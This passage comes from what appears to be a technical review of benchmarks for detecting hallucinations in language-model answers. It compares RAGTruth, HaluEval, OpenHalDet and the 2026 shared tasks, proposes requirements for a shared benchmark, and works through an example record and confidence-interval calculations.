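None of the benchmarks described so far compares document-grounded checks, uncertainty methods and trained detectors on the same human-labelled answers. The main obstacle is that uncertainty methods need token probabilities or repeated answers from the model that wrote the text, and datasets such as RAGTruth don't include them. Document-grounded checks need only text, so they can score answers that a model wrote years ago.

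### Human labels without token probabilities

RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in answers from six models, but the dataset records only the text of those answers, not their token probabilities. Running the models again would produce probabilities for new answers, which nobody has labelled.

Agnimo and colleagues recovered the missing probabilities by teacher forcing, which means running each recorded answer back through the model that generated it. This works because a token's probability depends only on the model's weights and the preceding text. But it requires access to those weights, which rules out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they used answers from only three of the six models. Teacher forcing also can't recover the other answers a model might have given, so computing semantic entropy still requires new samples from the original prompt.

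Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty methods out of their RAGTruth results because they didn't trust a substitute model's uncertainty. Suppose the generator gives 1926 a probability of 0.9 as the date of Sibelius's last symphony, and a substitute that has learned the right date gives it 0.05. The low probability exposes the error, but it doesn't measure the generator's own uncertainty. A trained probe can still use a substitute, because it learns from labels which of the substitute's signals go with errors.

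Leaving out uncertainty methods avoids a misleading result, but it also means they can't be compared with other methods on RAGTruth's human labels. SIRIN includes uncertainty methods only in its SQuAD 2.0 comparison, which covers one small generator.

The same obstacle may explain why Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who tested 22 methods on RAGTruth, found that every AUROC fell between 0.43 and 0.57. They conclude that RAGTruth is unsolved for detectors based on internal states. But none of their twelve models is among the six that wrote RAGTruth's answers, so the methods that use no labels were measuring the uncertainty of a model that hadn't written the answers. This can't fully explain the probes' low scores, since SIRIN's probes also used a substitute model and reached 0.77 to 0.88. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, which may have been too few.

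### The requirements

The closest published list of requirements is in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, which gives seven: naturally occurring hallucinations, human-verified test labels, long contexts, training labels with realistic mistakes, both contradictions and unsupported additions, several generators, and several domains. The paper reviews 23 earlier benchmarks and finds that none meets all seven. Its own dataset, TRIVIA+, meets them all, but this is less impressive because the same team wrote the list.

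A fair comparison of detectors needs more than the seven properties of good data. For legal reasons, TRIVIA+ does not name the commercial model that wrote a third of its answers. Other researchers therefore can't recover that model's token probabilities, so they can't test most uncertainty methods on those answers.

Other requirements come from work on evaluation. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) treats a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together, so two scores are comparable only if the benchmarks have sufficiently similar targets, units, labels, metrics and examples. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) and *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) also deal with hidden tests and unstable rankings in their shared tasks, which are competitions on common data.

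The table lists twelve requirements, each with a failure from earlier experiments. "Inferred" means the requirement follows from the failure, not from a published recommendation.

| Requirement | Failure behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A stated target (factuality or faithfulness) and unit (answer, claim or span) | Short references turn some true answers into "hallucinations" | Belikova and Rykov |
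| Shared answers, stored with samples, token probabilities and internal states | Uncertainty methods can't use all of RAGTruth's human labels | Li and colleagues |
| Human checks of the test labels | The choice of automatic labels changes which detector ranks first | *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* |
| Evidence as a separate input, with a record of which detectors used it | AlignScore had a Wikipedia page that the uncertainty methods lacked | Separate input: Li and colleagues; record of use: inferred |
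| Separate tables by access and by use of training labels | OpenHalDet's best white-box detectors also learned from labels | Access: Li and colleagues; labels: inferred |
| Training and test data from different domains | LARS lost most of its advantage on a different task | Inferred |
| Baselines that use only length or a constant score | Counting tokens matched the best estimator on RAGTruth | Agnimo and colleagues; Vázquez and colleagues |
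| Measures of ranking, rejection and calibration | A detector can rank answers well but have a threshold that fails on new data | Agnimo and colleagues; Vashurin and colleagues |
| The cost of each detector | Semantic entropy took about 100 times as long as perplexity in OpenHalDet | Li and colleagues |
| A rule for refusals, with results under both common rules | The same answers can have an error rate of 37.5% or 50% | Inferred |
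| Hidden or new test questions | Researchers set thresholds and score directions on the test answers | Alansari and colleagues; Vázquez and colleagues |
| An interval for every score | OpenHalDet's HumanEval scores are too imprecise to rank detectors | Vázquez and colleagues |

### Why answers, claims and spans need separate tables

Belikova and Rykov give an example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used with each. The same problem arises with the Sibelius answer, "Sibelius composed seven symphonies and finished the last one in 1926". A detector that marks only "1926" has a character-level F1 of 1 if the annotator marked the same four characters. If the annotator marked all 29 characters of "finished the last one in 1926", recall falls to 4/29 and F1 to 0.24.

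People disagree about such boundaries too. Mu-SHROOM was a 2025 shared task on marking hallucinated spans in 14 languages. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) describe their entry and note that the exact boundaries of a hallucination are hard to find. The organisers kept each annotator's marks separately, so Belikova and Rykov could measure the disagreement. Using 154 English answers with about 11 annotators each, they treated one annotator at a time as the detector and scored that person against the others.

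| Metric | Against the majority's marks | Against everything any other annotator marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

A detector as good as a typical annotator would therefore have a character F1 of only about 0.65 on this data, so a score well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a detector is poor. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely inside a reference span, so it doesn't penalise a detector for marking only "1926". But it gives a perfect score to a detector that highlights a single character of each error. They recommend it only as a supplement to measures of overlap.

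Detectors that score whole answers also can't be fairly tested on spans. *SpanUQ* (2026) assigns these detectors' score for an answer to every span in it. Right and wrong spans then get identical scores, so even a perfect answer-level detector can't tell them apart. A shared benchmark could use the same answers for all three units but should report each unit in its own table.

### An example record

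A shared benchmark could add the generator's signals and several kinds of label to OpenHalDet's common format. The probabilities and samples in the record below are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task and domain | question with a document; music |
| Context | "Jean Sibelius composed seven symphonies. He completed the tone poem *Tapiola* in 1926." |
| Question | How many symphonies did Sibelius compose, and when did he finish the last one? |
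| Correct reference | seven; 1924 |
| Generator | model name, exact version, full prompt and sampling settings |
| Answer | "Sibelius composed seven symphonies and finished the last one in 1926." |
| Token probabilities | one per token, including 0.5 for "1926" |
| Ten samples | all say seven; five say 1926, three say 1924 and two say 1925 |
| Internal states | hidden states for each token of the answer |
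| Faithfulness labels | number of symphonies: supported; date: unsupported |
| Factuality labels | number of symphonies: true; date: false |
| Span marks | "1926" (two annotators); "finished the last one in 1926" (one annotator) |
| Refusal | no |
| Split | test |

Every kind of detector can score this record. MiniCheck would use the context and the answer, LARS the question, the answer and the token probabilities, and SAPLMA the hidden states. Semantic entropy would use the samples, which form clusters of 5, 3 and 2 and give an entropy of 1.03 nats. No detector may use the references or the labels.

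Separate labels for the two targets can also show what each detector is good at. If the generator had written 1924, a document-grounded check should flag the date in the faithfulness table, and a good factuality detector should accept it in the factuality table.

A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer produces about 0.26 megabytes of hidden states per token, at two bytes per number, so storing them for 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take more than 500 gigabytes. Li and colleagues average the hidden states over each answer by default, which would reduce the total to under 3 gigabytes, but probes that mark individual names and dates need the states for each token. For open models, the benchmark could instead record the exact model version and let users recompute the states.

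The record for answers from closed models would be incomplete. The benchmark should still include these answers because many applications use closed models, but it should report them in a table limited to the detectors that can run on them.

### Splits and baselines

A random split leaves similar questions in the training and test sets, so a probe can succeed by learning features of the dataset. The *Halluscoring* task avoids part of this problem by testing detectors on new questions, with answers from generators seen in training in one subtask and from new generators in another. A shared benchmark would also need to test detectors on a new domain, such as medical questions for a detector trained on history and geography.

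Simple baselines can reveal remaining shortcuts, such as recognising which dataset a question comes from. In the 900 human-labelled answers from Valjakka and colleagues, the error rate was 72.3% for HotpotQA and about 30% for both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, so a detector that only recognised HotpotQA questions would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on the pooled answers. A benchmark should therefore compute AUROC for each dataset separately before averaging.

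Some measures can't be interpreted without a baseline. Agnimo and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where a detector that gives every answer the same score gets a value equal to the error rate. On PreciseWikiQA, the generators got 86% to 93% of the answers wrong, so such a detector would score 0.86 to 0.93.

Rank-calibration error measures whether higher uncertainty consistently goes with lower average quality. Unlike ordinary calibration error, it doesn't require scores to be probabilities, so it suits raw scores such as perplexity. A benchmark could report it for every detector and report ordinary calibration error only for detectors whose scores are meant to be probabilities.

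### How many answers a benchmark needs

Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC, A, from the number of wrong answers, n_w, and right answers, n_r:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_w × n_r)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random wrong answers both get a higher risk score than a random right one. Q₂ estimates the chance that one random wrong answer gets a higher score than two random right ones.

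For an AUROC of 0.80 with 500 wrong and 500 right answers, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711:

SE² = [0.16 + 499 × 0.0267 + 499 × 0.0711] / 250,000 = 0.000196

The standard error is 0.014, so the 95% interval is about ±0.027 (1.96 standard errors). Halving the interval would take four times as many answers. The interval also depends on the balance of correct and wrong answers. With 1,000 answers of which only 100 are wrong, it is ±0.053.

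Comparing two detectors on the same answers is more precise than these intervals suggest, because an unusually hard set of answers lowers both scores. If the detectors were tested on separate sets of this size, the difference between their AUROCs would have an interval of about ±0.039. On the same answers, with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors in the two AUROCs, the interval would be about ±0.017, just narrow enough to separate 0.82 from 0.80. Agnimo and colleagues compute paired intervals by resampling the test answers and scoring both detectors on each resample.

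The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If several generators answer the same question, their results are correlated, so the benchmark should resample whole questions instead of single answers.

A benchmark should give intervals for ranks as well as scores. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled their test set 25,000 times, the team that came first in English on one of the three measures had a 95% interval for its rank from 1st to 10th place.

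### How six benchmarks compare

HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, is the weakest test of detectors among the six in the next table. It covers question answering, dialogue and summarisation, and many of its hallucinations come from a language model told to produce them. Such errors are easy to collect, but they differ from natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that a fine-tuned text classifier had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, but only 66% to 69% on datasets with natural errors. Half the answers in HaluEval's question-answering part are wrong, compared with about a third in the other datasets. This higher share raises F1 somewhat but probably explains only a small part of the gap.

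Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a text-similarity measure that reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The measure uses the text of the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have, so the classifier's result is better evidence of a shortcut than this score. The labels also aren't fully reliable, because a model may write a true answer when told to hallucinate, and the supposedly correct answers may contain unintended errors.

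| Benchmark | Target | Source of the answers | Labels | Generator's signals | Evidence for detectors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | varies by task | includes a model told to hallucinate | partly human | no | context for questions | varies by paper |
| RAGTruth | faithfulness | six models from 2023 | human | recoverable for open models | yes | varies by paper |
| LLM-AggreFact | faithfulness | 11 existing datasets | human | no | yes | balanced accuracy |
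| HalluMix | faithfulness | existing datasets | – | no | yes | accuracy and F1 |
| LM-Polygraph's benchmark | varies by task | the models under test | automatic, with human checks of some claims | yes | not used | PRR |
| OpenHalDet | varies by task | the models under test | one LLM judge | yes | stored but not tested | AUROC |

(Li and colleagues' description of HalluMix doesn't cover the origin of its labels.)

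None of the benchmarks combines human labels with the generator's signals, since those that include the signals rely on automatic labels. RAGTruth is a partial exception because it has human labels and open models can supply the missing signals.

OpenHalDet comes closest overall to a shared benchmark, because it stores the generator's signals, groups detectors by the model access they need and reports the resources they use. It still lacks human-checked labels, splits by domain, a document-grounded check and a length baseline.

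Adding human labels to OpenHalDet's stored answers may be the easiest way to fill the gap. At two minutes per short answer, one person could check 1,000 answers in about 33 hours, though long answers would take more work. Another option is to start from Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers. Three open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) generated them, so teacher forcing could supply the token probabilities and hidden states.

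### Shared tasks in 2026

Mu-SHROOM belongs to a series of shared tasks that began with SHROOM in 2024. In the 2026 edition, SHROOM-Visions, detectors mark and classify errors in Chinese, English, French and Italian answers about images. The organisers withheld the labels of 4,800 test answers, and 27 teams made 623 submissions.

A third of the test answers are texts in which people deliberately inserted errors. Vázquez and colleagues included them because benchmarks built from the output of a few models go out of date as those models are replaced. The approach conflicts with *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, which calls for natural hallucinations. The evidence for the approach is mixed, since team rankings on human-written answers and on randomly sampled model answers correlated at 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the language and the measure.

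The stored-text obstacle also can't be overcome when humans wrote the errors. No model generated these texts, so there is no generator's uncertainty for teacher forcing to recover. Such answers can test document-grounded checks and judges, but a benchmark for all detectors would have to keep them separate from model-generated answers.

SHROOM-Visions includes a baseline that marks nothing. Depending on the language, 15.5% to 25.5% of the test answers contain no annotated error, and a detector gets full credit for leaving such an answer unmarked. The baseline should therefore have an average overlap score of about 0.16 to 0.26, while the best systems averaged 0.51. Systems left 30.7% to 46.0% of answers unmarked, and Vázquez and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether they were right to do so.

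*Halluscoring*, which covers Arabic question answering, comes closer to what a shared benchmark needs in its labels, splits and secrecy. People labelled answers from 17 models to 827 questions. For the final test, the organisers ran the teams' code on questions the teams had never seen. The best systems had an AUROC of 0.772 on new questions and 0.767 on new questions answered by new generators. These similar scores don't show that detectors transfer to new generators without loss, because different teams won the two tests and the test sets differed. The set with new generators also had only 412 answers, so the confidence interval for its AUROC is at least ±0.05.

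The rules prevent a comparison of all detectors. Every entry had to use a fine-tuned open model with at most 13 billion parameters, and the organisers banned search and retrieval, which excludes document-grounded checks. Some of the answers come from closed models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet, whose hidden states are unavailable. The main dataset also includes only questions that consistently trigger hallucinations, so calibration on this test is weak evidence of calibration on ordinary questions.

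Another part of *Halluscoring* scores detectors twice, once with only the question and the answer, and once with six candidate answers, one of them correct. Reporting the two results separately shows how much the additional information helps. A shared benchmark could do the same by scoring detectors with and without a source document.

### One benchmark for many uses

A common objection is that researchers will tune their detectors to any popular benchmark. Even without deliberate tuning, repeated attempts raise the best score. If a team submits 20 equally good versions of a detector, and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 0.014, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.026 on average. That is more than the gap between many leading methods. In practice, the gain would be smaller because versions of one detector tend to make similar errors.

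Hidden questions limit this problem but create others. Organisers have to run the code themselves, so they may restrict model size. A detector that uses a web search or a commercial judge would also send the hidden questions to another company. One compromise is to publish most of the records for development, hide the rest, and replace the hidden ones regularly. Each replacement would need new human labels, so the benchmark would need ongoing funding.

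The other part of the objection is that no set of questions can represent every use. Agnimo and colleagues found unstable rankings, which supports this point, and an average over many tasks would hide the differences a developer needs to see.

This is a strong argument against a single overall ranking, but a weaker one against shared records and procedures. A hospital could put its own questions, documents and labelled answers into the common format and run the same detectors and baselines. It could then compare its results with the published ones, and could easily reject a detector that did well on the public tables but no better than answer length on the hospital's own records.
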